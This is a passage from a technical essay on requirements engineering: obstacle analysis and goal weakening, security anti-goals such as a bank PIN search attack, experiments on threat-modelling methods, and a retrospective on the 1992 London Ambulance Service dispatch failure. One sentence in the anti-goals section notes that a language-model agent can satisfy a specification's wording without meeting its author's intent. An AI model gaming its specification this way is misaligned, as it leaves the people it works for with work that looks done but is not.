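This is now harder to meet, because invitations have to arrive N days ahead. Weakening the goal has moved a burden from the participants to whoever sends the invitations, which is an improvement here because a scheduler can send invitations early, whereas participants can't attend a meeting they don't know about.

It works less well for an ambulance that breaks down. The original goal is that a mobilised ambulance eventually intervenes at the incident. The weakened version applies only if the ambulance does not break down on the way:

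Mobilized(a, inc) ∧ (¬Breakdown(a) W Intervention(a, inc)) ⇒ ◇ Intervention(a, inc)

Propagation then strengthens the sibling goal, which now requires the service to mobilise, for every reported incident, an ambulance that will not break down before it arrives. No dispatcher can realise this goal, because the choice of ambulance would depend on a future event. Van Lamsweerde and Letier therefore say that this goal also needs to be refined and weakened. One solution is to mobilise a replacement whenever an ambulance breaks down, much as van Lamsweerde suggests for when one gets lost.

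If nobody can meet the stronger sibling, the analysts have to weaken the parent goal instead. They then face the same question one level higher, and the change may reach the top of the tree.

### Choosing a resolution

The choice of tactic depends on how likely the obstacle is, how many goals it obstructs, how important those goals are, and what each resolution would cost. Van Lamsweerde and Letier leave the estimates to risk analysis, but as a rule of thumb they prefer the resolution that removes more obstacles when two cost about the same.

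A resolution that covers several obstacles often addresses a goal higher in the tree. If crews overlook orders on their terminals, for example, a sound could alert them, but that deals with only one obstacle. The system could instead detect any allocated ambulance that has not responded and reallocate the incident. This takes longer in each case, but it works no matter why the ambulance did not respond. Some obstacles are serious mainly in combination, as in the London failures, and then it makes sense to choose a resolution that deals with the combination.

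Cailliau (2018), in *Software Requirements Engineering*, treats the choice of countermeasures as an optimisation problem. In his example, a system must supply water when a cooling system fails, with a required success rate of 95%. Based on estimates of how often each obstacle occurs, the rate without countermeasures is 81.74%. Six candidate countermeasures give 64 possible selections, 24 of which reach 95%. If every countermeasure costs the same, the cheapest solution uses two, and the best pair is repairing the cooling system and providing backup power. A backup pump alone gives 94.94%. Having software instead of a human operator request the water gives 81.77%, so automating that step would achieve almost nothing.

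Adding countermeasures can lower a system's success rate. In *Runtime Monitoring and Resolution of Probabilistic Obstacles to System Goals* (2017), Cailliau and van Lamsweerde calculated success rates for a flood detection system. The best pair of countermeasures gave 81%, and adding two more lowered the rate to 77%.

A resolution usually introduces new goals, which need refining, assigning and checking for obstacles of their own, since a countermeasure such as a backup pump can also fail. To decide whether another round of analysis is worthwhile, Cailliau compares the success rate if the countermeasure always works with the rate if it never does. For the backup pump the difference is 13.2 percentage points, so he considers its obstacles worth studying. New goals can also conflict with old ones. For instance, a barrier that holds ambulances back may interfere with the goal of leaving within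 3 minutes. Cailliau's method rejects selections that contain contradictory countermeasures but does not handle conflicts between their subgoals. The analysis stops when people are willing to accept the remaining obstacles.

There are reasons not to choose a resolution too early. Van Lamsweerde and Letier point out that an obstacle may turn out to be more serious than it first seemed, because it also obstructs important goals that nobody had identified yet. A team that commits to a resolution may also stop considering alternatives that would have suited the final system better.

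Estimates of likelihood can also be wrong or go out of date, so in their 2017 paper Cailliau and van Lamsweerde leave part of the decision until the system is running. The software monitors how often obstacles occur and switches to another countermeasure when an important goal is met less often than required. The flood detection system, for example, can start measuring speed with a camera when its usual method becomes unreliable. This works only for countermeasures that somebody has prepared in advance and that software can activate, so it would not help with redesigning the printed orders or retraining the crews.

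### Keeping exceptions separate from the ideal model

The tactics produce one countermeasure at a time and do not specify where it belongs in the goal tree. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde, in *Integrating Exception Handling in Goal Models*, addressed this problem in 2014. They attach each countermeasure to an *anchor*, the lowest goal above the obstructed one that the countermeasure can help to secure. The change should then have three properties:

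- Progress: at least one top-level goal becomes more likely to be met.
- Minimal change: goals that the obstacle does not affect remain at least as strong as before.
- Correctness: refinements that were complete, consistent and free of redundant subgoals remain so.

Finding the right anchor goal takes care. In one passage, the paper attaches the evacuation of a mine to the goal that the mine does not flood, but evacuation cannot prevent flooding. Elsewhere it correctly attaches evacuation to the goal that no miner drowns.

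Countermeasures can make a model unreadable even when they are in the right place. In the ambulance model, the goal that an allocated ambulance is mobilised within three minutes takes one line, but obstacle analysis added five countermeasures to it. Writing just three of them into the formula would add three alternatives, each with its own conditions and a six-minute deadline. The subgoals would also have to cover combinations of exceptions, which multiply as the list of exceptions grows.

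Cailliau and van Lamsweerde instead leave the original goal as it is and add annotations:

- *Except* O *then* K: if the obstacle O occurs, the countermeasure goal K takes over.
- *Provided* E: the goal applies only if E holds.
- *RelaxedTo* E: E is also an acceptable outcome.
- *Replaces* G: this goal has taken the place of an earlier goal G.

The first three can be translated exactly into ordinary goals and refinements, so the shorter notation loses no information. For example, the goal that no miner drowns has an exception for pump failure, in which case everyone must be out of the mine within 10 minutes. The goal that the assigned ambulance is mobilised once the order is printed has a *Provided* clause for the misdirected order, which adds the condition that no other ambulance takes it. Three further clauses on that goal cover an ambulance that has already left, one that has become unavailable,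 and an order that the crew ignores.

Analysts decide what counts as an exception and can later revise that decision. The ambulance model originally treated mobilisation at a station and mobilisation on the road as two normal cases. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde estimated that only 5% of allocations involved an ambulance away from its station, so they made mobilisation on the road an exception, which made the main model smaller.

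They tested the method on an ambulance model with 42 goals, 71 obstacles and 30 countermeasure goals. They report 34 exceptions attached to only 7 goals, and 28 *Provided* clauses on 6 goals. However, their counts for individual goals add up to 35 exceptions and 18 *Provided* clauses. One goal, that an ambulance's intervention resolves the incident, had 15 exceptions. The structure of the original model hardly changed.

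This shows that the notation can accommodate a realistic number of exceptions. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde also say that it made the model much easier to understand, but they were judging their own model and did not test whether other analysts understood it better or made fewer mistakes. Their prototype tool generated annotations and diagrams but could not propagate changes automatically through every kind of refinement. Cailliau still described that as an open problem in 2018.

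### Can weakening define a failure away?

If analysts weaken the goal to "an ambulance arrives unless it breaks down", a service with badly maintained vehicles could fully satisfy it. The specification would be more realistic, but patients would be no better off. If analysts can resolve any obstacle by excluding it from the goal, they can produce a model with no unresolved obstacles while the system fails as often as before.

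The progress property does not prevent this, because it compares the new version of a top-level goal with the old one, and the new version may be weaker. A weaker goal is satisfied in every case where the original was, and perhaps in others, so its satisfaction rate can rise even if the system's behavior doesn't change.

Propagating a weakened goal's effects to its parent goals makes the people who commissioned the system less likely to overlook what they are losing, though they may still accept the loss. After a goal is weakened, the refinement passes the completeness test only if another goal covers the excluded case or the parent is weakened too. Analysts who keep weakening parents eventually reach a goal such as "an ambulance reaches the scene within 14 minutes", where those people can see the loss.

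As safeguards, Cailliau also requires domain experts to validate weakened goals and gives top-level goals a required success rate, which may come from a regulation. The London ambulance standard, as van Lamsweerde presents it, requires arrival within 14 minutes in at least 95% of cases. An ambulance that breaks down and arrives late counts towards the 5% allowed to be late, however analysts word the lower-level goals. The required rate is a safeguard only if the top-level goal keeps its original wording, because reaching 95% of only those incidents in which no ambulance breaks down is a lower standard.

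The 2014 annotations also help, because a *Provided* clause records what the analysts have excluded. A reviewer can then ask what happens in each excluded case. The model covers the misdirected order if it also contains the goal that the system knows which ambulance went. If an excluded case has no such countermeasure, nobody in the model is responsible for handling it.

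## Anti-goals: obstacles that an adversary wants

Most of the obstacles in the ambulance and meeting examples arise by accident or through carelessness. Estimates of how often such an obstacle occurs become unreliable when somebody wants it to occur.

A bank's website might identify customers by account number and four-digit PIN. If all PINs are equally common, a customer who mistypes the account number has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting into a stranger's account. This hardly deserves attention as an accident, but a thief can write a program that tries the same PIN on many account numbers, and it should open about one account in every 10,000 it tries.

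Blocking one cause of an accident makes the accident rarer even if other causes remain, but a thief who finds one way blocked will try the next, so blocking it achieves little while an equally easy way stays open. Adversaries can also deliberately make events happen together that would rarely do so by accident. Van Lamsweerde gives the example of an air traffic control component that prevents collisions with the ground in *Elaborating Security Requirements by Construction of Intentional Anti-Models* (2004). Analysts who think only of accidents might overlook the possibility of several planes crashing into adjacent buildings at almost the same time, or judge it extremely unlikely. They might not do so if their model included terrorists who want to damage symbols of economic power.

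An *anti-goal* is an obstacle that an adversary intends to bring about, or a further aim that the obstacle serves. Analysts record anti-goals in an *anti-model*, along with the attackers, what they can observe and do, and the weaknesses they can exploit. Analysts build the anti-model alongside the ordinary goal model, which has no way to represent this information.

### From a security goal to an attack

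The method starts by negating security goals. Van Lamsweerde provides general patterns for confidentiality, privacy, integrity and availability, which analysts fill in with the sensitive data of their own system. For the bank, the confidentiality pattern gives the goal that no unauthorised person knows both the number and the PIN of an account. For every person *p* and account *acc*,

¬Authorized(p, acc) ⇒ ¬(Knowsₚ(acc.Number) ∧ Knowsₚ(acc.PIN))

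Knowsₚ means that the person has a value in memory and that the value is correct. Negating the goal gives the first anti-goal:

◇ ∃p, acc (¬Authorized(p, acc) ∧ Knowsₚ(acc.Number) ∧ Knowsₚ(acc.PIN))

The analyst then asks WHO could benefit from this. Van Lamsweerde suggests a thief, a hacker or the bank's own quality assurance team. Asking WHY a thief would want the numbers leads to a parent anti-goal, having the details needed for a payment, and then to a higher one, stealing money from accounts. These higher anti-goals are useful because they may have other refinements, such as ways to steal money without a PIN.

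Next, the analyst works downwards by asking HOW. To have the payment details, the thief must know which bank to attack, know how its accounts are structured, and obtain an account number with its PIN. Van Lamsweerde refines the last of these by regression. This time, instead of negating something that a goal needs, the analyst asks directly what would be enough to achieve the anti-goal. Each account has one PIN, but many accounts can share a PIN, and there are two ways to obtain a matching pair:

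- The thief knows an account number and finds its PIN.
- The thief knows a PIN and finds an account number that it fits.

Refinement again stops at conditions that a single agent can realise. A condition that the attacker can realise is an *anti-requirement*, and a condition of the software under attack is a *vulnerability*. In the second alternative, the anti-requirements are that the thief checks an account number against the known PIN and repeats this with other numbers until one matches. The vulnerability is that the bank's software allows these repeated checks. This reverses the roles in the ordinary model, since the bank's software is now part of the thief's environment and the attack depends on how it behaves.

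Finally, the analyst works out what the attacker can observe and control, and matches each anti-requirement to a capability such as guessing, eavesdropping or impersonation.

### Countermeasures and case studies

Banks commonly limit how many PINs anyone can try on one account, for example to three. This blocks the first alternative but not the second, in which the attacker tries only one PIN on each account and so never reaches the limit. Van Lamsweerde therefore derives two new security goals, one to prevent trying many PINs on one account and one to prevent trying one PIN on many accounts. The second would prevent a real attack that other researchers had already reported.

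Many of the tactics for resolving accidental obstacles also apply here. Van Lamsweerde adds three for security: stop the attacker from observing the vulnerability, stop the attacker from controlling the condition in the anti-requirement, or remove the vulnerability, as in the bank example. New goals can create new opportunities for attackers. With the three-attempt limit, somebody could shut customers out of their accounts by entering three wrong PINs for each. Van Lamsweerde leaves open when this cycle of attack and countermeasure should end.

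By 2004 there had been four case studies. One, of an online CD shop, showed that anyone could see a customer's order by guessing its number, and that the order-tracking page displayed these numbers in its web address. Another was of an online seller that used a separate payment company. The analysts started by negating an ordinary business goal, which gave a situation where the seller sends an item without being paid. They found that an attacker could come between the parties and misuse the system's own services. They could have missed this if they had negated only the standard security patterns.

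The cases are weaker evidence that the method finds unknown attacks, because the attacks on the bank and the CD shop were already public. *From System Goals to Intruder Anti-Goals* (van Lamsweerde, Brohez and colleagues, 2003) describes an earlier version of the bank example as a reconstruction of known attacks. The worked example also covers only thieves who search for a match. Neither countermeasure would stop a thief from sending customers a fake email that asks for both numbers.

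### Agents with interests of their own

Asking who wants an obstacle is less helpful when nobody wants it. The London ambulance crews who took each other's orders presumably did not want to make the dispatchers' records wrong. The errors were a side effect of whatever the crews were trying to do.

The i* framework suits such cases better because every actor in the model has goals. In *Security and Privacy Requirements Analysis within a Social Setting* (2003), Liu, Yu and Mylopoulos apply it to software that assists patients and doctors. A physician opening a practice has to decide who creates the medical records, where to store them and how to share them. Each option helps or harms qualities such as ease of use and privacy. Liu and colleagues rank combinations of these options by quality of care first, then ease of use, privacy and security. Of the two best combinations, one keeps the record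 on the patient's home computer and the other in the clinic's database. A doctor and a patient who rank the qualities differently could disagree about the options without either being an attacker.

Liu and colleagues look for abuses by treating every actor as "guilty until proven innocent". They suppose that each actor in turn keeps its normal goals and access rights but also has an illicit aim. A family doctor, for example, has legitimate access to patient data and could make an illegal profit from it. They then ask what the actor could do to everyone who depends on it, and follow the effects through the network of dependencies. An insurer's misuse of data can harm a patient who has no direct dealings with the insurer, because the patient's handheld device depends on a home computer, which depends on the hospital's system.

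Some remedies work whatever the actor wants. Liu and colleagues use a software tool to check that nobody has a permission that their tasks do not need, and that nobody combines roles whose permissions should stay separate. The first check would not stop the family doctor from selling patient data, because the doctor needs the data.

Liu and colleagues also use the word "attacker" for people who disclose information by accident and for software that misinterprets an instruction. This extends the analysis to staff who mean no harm, but it blurs the distinction between accidental and deliberate disclosure, which affects the choice of remedy because training may help someone who makes a mistake but will not deter a doctor who sells data.

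Van Lamsweerde objects that Liu and colleagues' approach identifies only insiders and does not model their malicious goals explicitly. The second criticism seems too strong, since the model includes the doctor's illegal profit as an aim. Liu and colleagues suggest treating outsiders as actors who share the Internet or a building with their victims. Van Lamsweerde thinks the strength of their approach is that it traces effects from one actor to another.

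Tropos, a software development method based on i*, carries these actors and dependencies through to the design. An extension, Secure Tropos, adds security constraints, such as a patient's requirement that the hospital share their record only with their consent.

An analyst can look for anti-goals without assuming bad intentions. For each assumption about a person, the analyst can ask what that person wants and whether the easiest way to get it would make the assumption false. The same question applies to a language-model agent that can satisfy the wording of a specification without doing what its author intended.

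### Experiments on finding threats

No controlled experiment seems to have compared anti-models with another method. The nearest evidence comes from related techniques such as attack trees and misuse cases. Attack trees look much like trees of anti-goals, but they need not start from a goal of the system. Misuse cases describe, step by step, how somebody abuses the system.

In *Comparing attack trees and misuse cases in an industrial setting*, Karpati, Redda and colleagues (2014) asked practitioners to look for threats at their workplace. They tended to find more threats with attack trees, as students had in two earlier experiments. Misuse cases tended to draw attention to threats from earlier stages of development. Labunets, whose 2016 doctoral thesis reviews such studies, reports that the practitioners spent around two hours on the task and that participants in an earlier experiment had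 only 30 minutes. The results may not hold for an analysis that takes weeks.

Two experiments included Secure Tropos, which is closer to anti-models because it starts from goals. In *Comparison of i\*-based and Use Case-based Security Modelling Initiatives* (2012), 50 students applied both Secure Tropos and misuse cases. The number of mitigations differed significantly between the two methods, but the number of threats did not.

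The other experiment, which Labunets reports, involved 15 master's students and 25 professionals studying part-time. They formed 15 groups, each of which used one of five methods to protect either a health records system or a smart electricity grid. Experts graded the proposed countermeasures on a four-point scale. The median grade was 4 for groups using SREP, a method based on tables of threats, and 3 for the others. With an average of three groups per method, Labunets could not draw a statistical conclusion about effectiveness. However, participants significantly preferred the three methods that start from threats, mainly because these gave them clear steps to follow. The implication for anti-models is unclear, because they start from goals but also have a definite sequence of steps.

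Comparisons of threat-based methods have given inconsistent results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Two Risk-Based Security Methods* (Labunets, Massacci and colleagues, 2013), 28 master's students worked in groups on four tasks, using both SREP and CORAS, which represents threats in diagrams. The groups found about 50% more threats with CORAS. In a later experiment, 29 students worked alone with CORAS and a different table-based method. They found about 40% more good-quality threats with the tables, but the difference was not statistically significant.

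A method that finds more threats does not necessarily find the important ones. *Efficiency and Automation in Threat Analysis of Software Systems* (Tuma, 2021) studied eSTRIDE, a variant of Microsoft's STRIDE method that focuses on important threats. eSTRIDE produced twice as many high-priority threats in the same amount of time.

### The attacker model is an assumption

Analysts' assumptions can be false because an ambulance crew can do less than they supposed, or because a thief can do more. Van Lamsweerde and colleagues expected anti-models to help analysts discard attacks that are unlikely or that nobody could carry out. This saves effort, but an attack discarded as impossible becomes a threat when somebody acquires the missing capability.

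Suppose the bank tries to prevent searches for account numbers by limiting failed logins from each Internet address. This works only if the thief has few addresses, because a thief who controls thousands of other people's computers can make a few attempts from each. Liu and colleagues record threats in their models as beliefs, because whether a threat exists depends on the designer's assumptions. Reviewers can then at least see those assumptions.

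*Analyzing Attack Strategies Through Anti-goal Refinement* acknowledges that the completeness of attack scenarios depends on the analyst's expertise. To provide more guidance, it uses three real attacks to derive a framework for refining anti-goals. This is a small sample, and future attackers may use other strategies. Amalio (2009) instead searches a model of the requirements for suspicious behaviour, without using any knowledge of past attacks. Like regression, this search cannot reveal a weakness in anything the model leaves out. Amalio also warns that proofs of a system's security can be misleading.

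Expertise may matter less for listing threats than for deciding what to do about them. Meland, Bernsmed and colleagues compared students with experts using bow-tie diagrams, which place the causes of an unwanted event on one side and its consequences on the other. The students found most of the threats that the experts had identified, as well as others. But they concentrated on prevention, while the experts gave more weight to handling incidents after they happen.

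Van Lamsweerde and colleagues also favoured prevention, based on a few small case studies. Prevention is the resolution most vulnerable to a mistake about the attacker, because it has to block the method the attacker actually uses. If a bank can detect and reverse a fraudulent transfer, however, it can return the customer's money without knowing how the thief obtained the PIN.

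## The London Ambulance Service failure of 1992, analysed in retrospect

The ambulance goals and obstacles in the preceding sections describe a real dispatching system. The London Ambulance Service brought it into full use on 26 October 1992 and had abandoned it entirely by 4 November. Van Lamsweerde and Letier used the case to check their techniques against actual failures. Their main source was South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993). The authority, which was responsible for the service, had appointed the head of another ambulance service, a computer auditor and a former chief conciliation officer to conduct the inquiry.

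### A system that needed near-perfect information

The service covered about 600 square miles and received between 1,300 and 1,600 emergency calls a day. Control room staff wrote the details of each call on a paper form, and a conveyor belt carried the forms to a colleague, who passed each one to the allocator for that part of London. The allocator chose an ambulance, and a dispatcher telephoned its station or radioed the ambulance. The process was slow, and staff had to rely on memory to notice that two calls were about the same incident.

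The new system was meant to automate most of this work. Crews would press buttons on a terminal in the vehicle to report each stage of a job, and a location system would track the vehicles. Software would use this information to propose the nearest available ambulance. If it was within 11 minutes of the incident, the person who took the call could send it immediately. Otherwise a specialist allocator would decide.

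The South West Thames Regional Health Authority's inquiry team found little wrong with this in principle, but it would work only if the computer had accurate records of where almost every vehicle was and what it was doing. In KAOS terms, this condition was a set of assumptions about crews, radios and tracking equipment. The team concluded that the project's managers never fully appreciated what would happen if the information was not near-perfect.

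After missing its original deadline of 8 January 1992, the London Ambulance Service introduced its dispatch system piece by piece, and trials exposed several problems. Crews' status reports were often incomplete, and messages overloaded the radio channels at shift changes. Because of a mistake in a formula, the system failed to identify every 53rd vehicle in the fleet. Crews sometimes took a different vehicle from the one the computer had allocated. The service kept going because staff had paper records, and because each allocator worked with a radio operator and a dispatcher and could correct the computer's records by hand.

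### The collapse of 26 and 27 October

At 7 a.m. on 26 October the service removed those safeguards. It stopped using paper, rearranged the control room, separated the allocators from the radio operators, and told staff to minimise voice contact with crews. It also began to treat London as one area instead of three divisions, and to use only the allocations the computer proposed. Eighty-one problem reports were unresolved, including two that the service itself had graded as serious enough to stop the system from functioning in operation until they were fixed.

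There were few incidents at first, and staff coped. As the number grew, so did the number of wrong records, and the errors began to reinforce one another:

- Wrong records produced exception messages, which staff had to deal with by hand. Unanswered messages generated more messages. The growing queue slowed the computer and pushed older messages off the top of the screen.
- The records showed fewer ambulances as free than there really were. The software therefore searched further away, which took longer, and often proposed a distant vehicle when a closer one was available.
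- Patients waited, and callers rang again to ask where the ambulance was. There were too few people to answer, and the average ringing time peaked at about ten minutes.
- Crews became frustrated by the delays and by the public's reaction. The inquiry team thought this may have led more of them to press the buttons in the wrong order or take another vehicle, which would have made the records worse.

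At one point staff cleared the queue of exception messages to speed up the computer, which probably left more incidents without an ambulance. Finkelstein and Dowell's *A Comedy of Errors* mentions one ambulance that arrived after undertakers had taken the patient's body away. Another responded to a stroke call after 11 hours, by which time the patient had made their own way to hospital.

Crews carried fewer patients on the two days than on an average October day, and the number of calls, adjusted for repeats, was only 6% above average. The service's managers had nevertheless suggested that the days were unusually busy. The computer broadly did what its designers had intended and did not break down, but the assumptions it relied on about the world were false, as with Jackson's worn lift gear.

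*Safety failure*, an account on a University of Cambridge website, repeats a belief that the failures of October and November caused about 20 deaths. South West Thames Regional Health Authority's team stated in February 1993 that no coroner's court had concluded that a late ambulance caused a death. That does not prove that the delays did no harm.

### The crash of 4 November

On the afternoon of 27 October the service went back to a partly manual arrangement, which worked reasonably well for a week. Shortly after 2 a.m. on 4 November, the system slowed down and then froze. Restarting the workstations did not help. Staff listened to the voice recordings to make sure they had not lost any calls, and then switched to paper. Few calls came in at that hour, so the disruption was limited.

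This time the cause was a programming error. About three weeks earlier, one of the supplier's programmers had left in some code that took up a little of the server's memory each time the system mobilised a vehicle and never released that memory. Eventually the server ran out. A second server should have taken over, but the supplier had set up this fallback only for the paperless version of the system. The control room was using printers, which the project had hastily added in January as a stopgap, and nobody had tested a server failure in that arrangement.

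### Rebuilding the goals and deriving the obstacles

Van Lamsweerde and Letier began with the commonsense goal that every incident is resolved. They refined it step by step, adding goals that the inquiry team had stated or implied. Writing the goals as formulas helped them find missing ones. The model has nine agents, including the dispatching software, the location system, the station printer and the ambulance crew.

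They then derived obstacles for each leaf goal, using regression, patterns and informal heuristics. Some of these obstacles have little to do with dispatching. For example, one leaf goal is that an incident is resolved once an ambulance crew intervenes. For that to happen, every injured patient must receive the critical resources they need, and a hospital must admit them. They negated these two conditions and refined the results, which produced obstacles such as an ambulance with too little equipment and a hospital with no free bed.

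They also refined the two obstacles to a mobilised ambulance arriving within 11 minutes. The resulting tree, in plain words, is as follows:

- The ambulance is no longer mobilised for the incident.
  - Its destination changes, for example because the crew confuse the location.
  - The crew forget the destination.
  - Somebody cancels the mobilisation.
- The ambulance stops or goes in the wrong direction.
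  - It stops because of a breakdown, an accident or traffic.
  - It goes the wrong way because of a traffic diversion, or because the crew are lost in unfamiliar territory.

The last obstacle fits the inquiry team's findings. Because the new system ignored the boundaries between divisions, crews often had to work further and further from their home stations, in areas they did not know.

Van Lamsweerde and Letier compared their obstacles with what had happened in October and November 1992. They published two tables, which cover the subgoals of two goals: that the allocated ambulance is mobilised, and that the system has a record of the mobilisation. These are some of the rows, with simplified wording:

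| Agent | Leaf goal | Obstacle | Event in 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatching software | Order goes to the ambulance's station | Software does not send the order | No telephone line free |
| Dispatching software | Order goes to the ambulance's station | Order goes to the wrong station | None listed |
| Station printer | Printer prints the order | Order does not print | None listed |
| Ambulance crew | Allocated ambulance leaves when the order is printed | Another ambulance takes the order | Crews take a different vehicle |
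| Ambulance crew | Crew acknowledge the mobilisation | Crew forget to acknowledge it | Crews do not press the status buttons |
| Communications | Acknowledgement reaches the control room | Acknowledgement does not arrive | Bottleneck or radio blackspot |
| Dispatching software | Software records the acknowledgement | Software ignores it | System fails to catch all the data |

Van Lamsweerde and Letier concluded that their obstacles covered the various problems that had occurred, as well as many that could have occurred but did not. Of the 35 rows in the two tables, 8 list an event from 1992, and two of those 8 are about the same obstacle, another ambulance taking the order. Neither table includes wrong vehicle locations, which contributed much to the collapse. That obstacle, the one they obtained by negation alone, belongs to a different part of the goal model.

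### The effect of hindsight

The comparison shows that obstacle analysis can represent most of the operational problems of October 1992 and connect each one to the goal it defeats. The comparison is much weaker evidence that analysts would have found these problems in 1991, because van Lamsweerde and Letier invented the method, applied it themselves, and built the goal model from the same document that describes the failures.

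Some of the obstacles seem to reflect this. The tables list "established work practice" as one reason for another ambulance taking an order. The general heuristics would not obviously lead to that answer, but the inquiry team had used almost the same phrase for the same behaviour. Many of the events in the tables also resemble the inquiry report's 11 possible reasons why the computer had wrong information about the fleet. Seven of the 11 have a counterpart in the tables. The other four are missing or swapped callsigns, vehicle terminals that disagreed with the control room's screens, wrong vehicle locations, and too few people to answer calls.

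The comparison may also understate the method's success in places. For example, swapped callsigns could lead the software to record an acknowledgement for the wrong ambulance. The tables include that obstacle but list no event for it.

It is also hard to decide what counts as a match. The obstacle "Software does not send the order" does little more than negate the leaf goal, and negating every leaf goal this way would cover every failure without identifying any causes. A high coverage rate is therefore informative only if someone has decided beforehand how specific an obstacle must be.

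The remaining 27 rows have no event beside them. Some probably describe real risks that did not materialise in those few days. Earlier in 1992, for instance, the control room failed to send an ambulance because a printer was off and the incident details disappeared from its memory. This is close to the obstacle in which a station printer does not print an order. Other rows may describe events too unlikely to be worth analysing. Van Lamsweerde and Letier did not separate the two kinds, so the false alarm rate is unknown.

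Other researchers have used the same case. Finkelstein and Dowell presented it to a workshop on software specification in 1996, and Breitman, Leite and Finkelstein based a survey of requirements engineering on it in 1999. *Using Meta-Model-Driven Views to Address Scalability in i\* Models* (You, 2004) calls it a standard exemplar and describes an i\* analysis of it that took 79 diagrams. A shared case makes methods easier to compare, but a method's success on it is not independent confirmation when everyone has read the same account of what went wrong.

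### The software fault and the managerial causes

Neither table mentions the memory error or the untested fallback. "Software does not send the order" covers the symptom, since a frozen computer sends no orders. An analyst who asked why might have thought of a server failure and proposed a backup server, but the service had already specified one. The mistakes came later, when the supplier left faulty code in the program and set up the backup for a different arrangement. Obstacle analysis tests goals and assumptions but cannot show that the finished program matches them.

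Obstacle analysis might still have helped with the fallback. One goal is that the second server takes over, and an obstacle to it is that the control room is not using the arrangement the supplier set the server up for. However, to find this obstacle, the project team would have had to repeat the analysis when they added the printers.

The tables also leave out procurement, the timetable and training, although South West Thames Regional Health Authority's inquiry team found serious problems with all three. The service accepted a bid of £937,463, about £700,000 below the next one, and the quotation for developing the dispatching software was only £35,000. The small company that led the project had never built a similar system. Consultants had advised allowing 19 months even for a ready-made package, but managers set a deadline about five months after they signed the contract. Much of the training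 took place so early that staff had lost the skills by the time they needed them. The Health Secretary, Virginia Bottomley, told Parliament that the inquiry had found "a series of failures on all sides" (Hansard, 1993).

Nobody can reasonably expect obstacle analysis to evaluate a bid. Finkelstein and Dowell give the interplay between procurement and specification as an example of a problem beyond the state of the art. But managerial decisions also determine whether anybody acts on a list of obstacles. The service went ahead even though several of the problems in the tables had appeared during the trials and unsuccessful bidders had questioned the capacity of the communications system in 1991.

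Van Lamsweerde and Letier's argument for starting obstacle analysis early is somewhat persuasive here, since a list of obstacles in early 1991 could have led to a different design. But the list would have gone to managers who had ignored advice about the timetable. Finkelstein and Dowell distinguish between showing that a technique would avoid a particular problem and showing that it would work under the real project's management and organisation. They consider the second, which they call "ecological validity", significantly harder to demonstrate, and the retrospective study addresses only the first.

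### Combinations of obstacles

Van Lamsweerde and Letier observe that obstacles can do more damage together than separately, and that this clearly happened in 1992. Finkelstein and Dowell came to a similar view after rereading the inquiry report. At first it seemed to them that everything had gone wrong, but they later saw the failure as a "normal accident", Charles Perrow's term for accidents that result from interactions within a complex system.

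A table with one obstacle per row does not show how obstacles interact. If a crew forgets to acknowledge an order, one record is wrong, and staff can correct it. But if many records are wrong, staff fall behind, and the delay creates more errors. An obstacle that is trivial at 7 a.m. can therefore be disastrous later in the day, when errors have accumulated.

Obstacle trees can represent combinations through AND-refinements, but analysts have to decide which combinations to examine. The 35 rows give 595 pairs and 6,545 groups of three. A tree also does not easily represent a condition that is both a cause and an effect, as the crews' frustration was. The inquiry team instead drew a cause-and-effect diagram with loops. Van Lamsweerde and Letier suggest building a cause-effect graph from the goal and obstacle models to assess the impact of each obstacle. To predict a collapse, analysts would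 also have to estimate how quickly errors arise and how quickly staff can correct them.

Most of the same obstacles were already present in the months before 26 October, but allocators and radio operators kept correcting the records. In KAOS terms, they were restoring a goal each time it failed. If the project had recorded this work as a goal, managers might have noticed that their new arrangement left nobody able to do it. A list of individual obstacles would have barely changed between 25 and 26 October, so it would not have revealed this problem.

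### What a prospective test would need

In a fairer test, analysts would work only from documents written before a system came into use, and would submit their lists of obstacles before anyone knew how it would perform. Other people, acting as judges, would later compare the lists with a record of what went wrong, using a rule fixed in advance for how specific an obstacle must be to count as a match. The judges should not know which method produced which list. They would also count the failures that no analyst had predicted and the obstacles that domain experts considered impossible or trivial.

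The test would also need a comparison group, such as experienced dispatchers who spend the same amount of time using HAZOP guidewords. Without one, a good result might come from the analysts' knowledge of ambulances or the hours they spent. To assess ecological validity, researchers would have to track what the project team did with each list.

Major collapses are too rare to provide much data, but minor problems are common. By 26 October 1992 the London project had accumulated 1,513 problem reports. Comparing such reports from several projects would be much more informative than comparing two famous failures.

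Later failures can also help test whether obstacle analysis anticipates failures. London Ambulance Service's *Report on the New Year's Day 2017 Computer Aided Dispatch system outage* (2017) covers an outage that van Lamsweerde and Letier could not have known about when they published their obstacles in 2000. But the service had long since replaced the 1992 system, so an analyst would first have to update the goal model without reading about the 2017 outage.

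## Learning obstacles and missing assumptions from counterexamples

Deriving obstacles by regression takes patience and some skill with temporal logic. In 2012, Alrajeh and colleagues replaced regression with a loop between two programs. One finds a way for a goal to fail, and the other turns that failure into a general condition. Researchers have since used similar loops to revise goals and to find or correct assumptions about the environment.

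### Model checking and inductive logic programming

A model checker searches all the behaviour permitted by a formal description of a system for violations of a given property. If it finds one, it returns the sequence of events as a counterexample. Here the description is a *labelled transition system*, a set of states joined by arrows that are labelled with events. Events change facts about the world. For example, a signal is at stop from the event "set to stop" until the event "set to go". Alrajeh, Kramer and colleagues point out in *Automated Support for Diagnosis and Repair* that a counterexample shows the symptoms of a fault, but the engineer still has to work out the cause.

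Inductive logic programming is a form of machine learning that produces logical rules from background knowledge, positive examples and negative examples. It looks for a hypothesis that, together with the background knowledge, entails all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. The person setting up the task also specifies what form the rules may take, since the number of possible rules would otherwise be enormous. The method can produce a rule from one positive and one negative example, so the result depends heavily on which examples are used.

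### The cycle and the train example

The 2012 technique has six steps:

1. A program builds a transition system from the background properties, which at first are just the known domain properties.
2. The model checker compares this system with the goal and returns a counterexample. If there is none, the cycle ends.
3. The model checker also finds a *witness*, a trace in which the goal is met.
4. The learning program looks for conditions that are true of the counterexample and false of the witness. These are the candidate obstacles.
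5. The engineer selects the candidates that seem likely and severe, and can add domain properties that the candidates bring to mind.
6. The negations of the selected obstacles join the background properties, and the cycle starts again.

In step 3, a trace in which the signal is never at stop would trivially satisfy the goal "whenever the signal is at stop, the train stops", but it would give the learner no useful information. Alrajeh and colleagues therefore give the model checker the opposite property, "whenever the signal is at stop, the train does not stop". In any trace that violates this property, the signal is at stop and the train stops.

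In their train example, the goal is

StopSignal ⇒ ○TrainStopped

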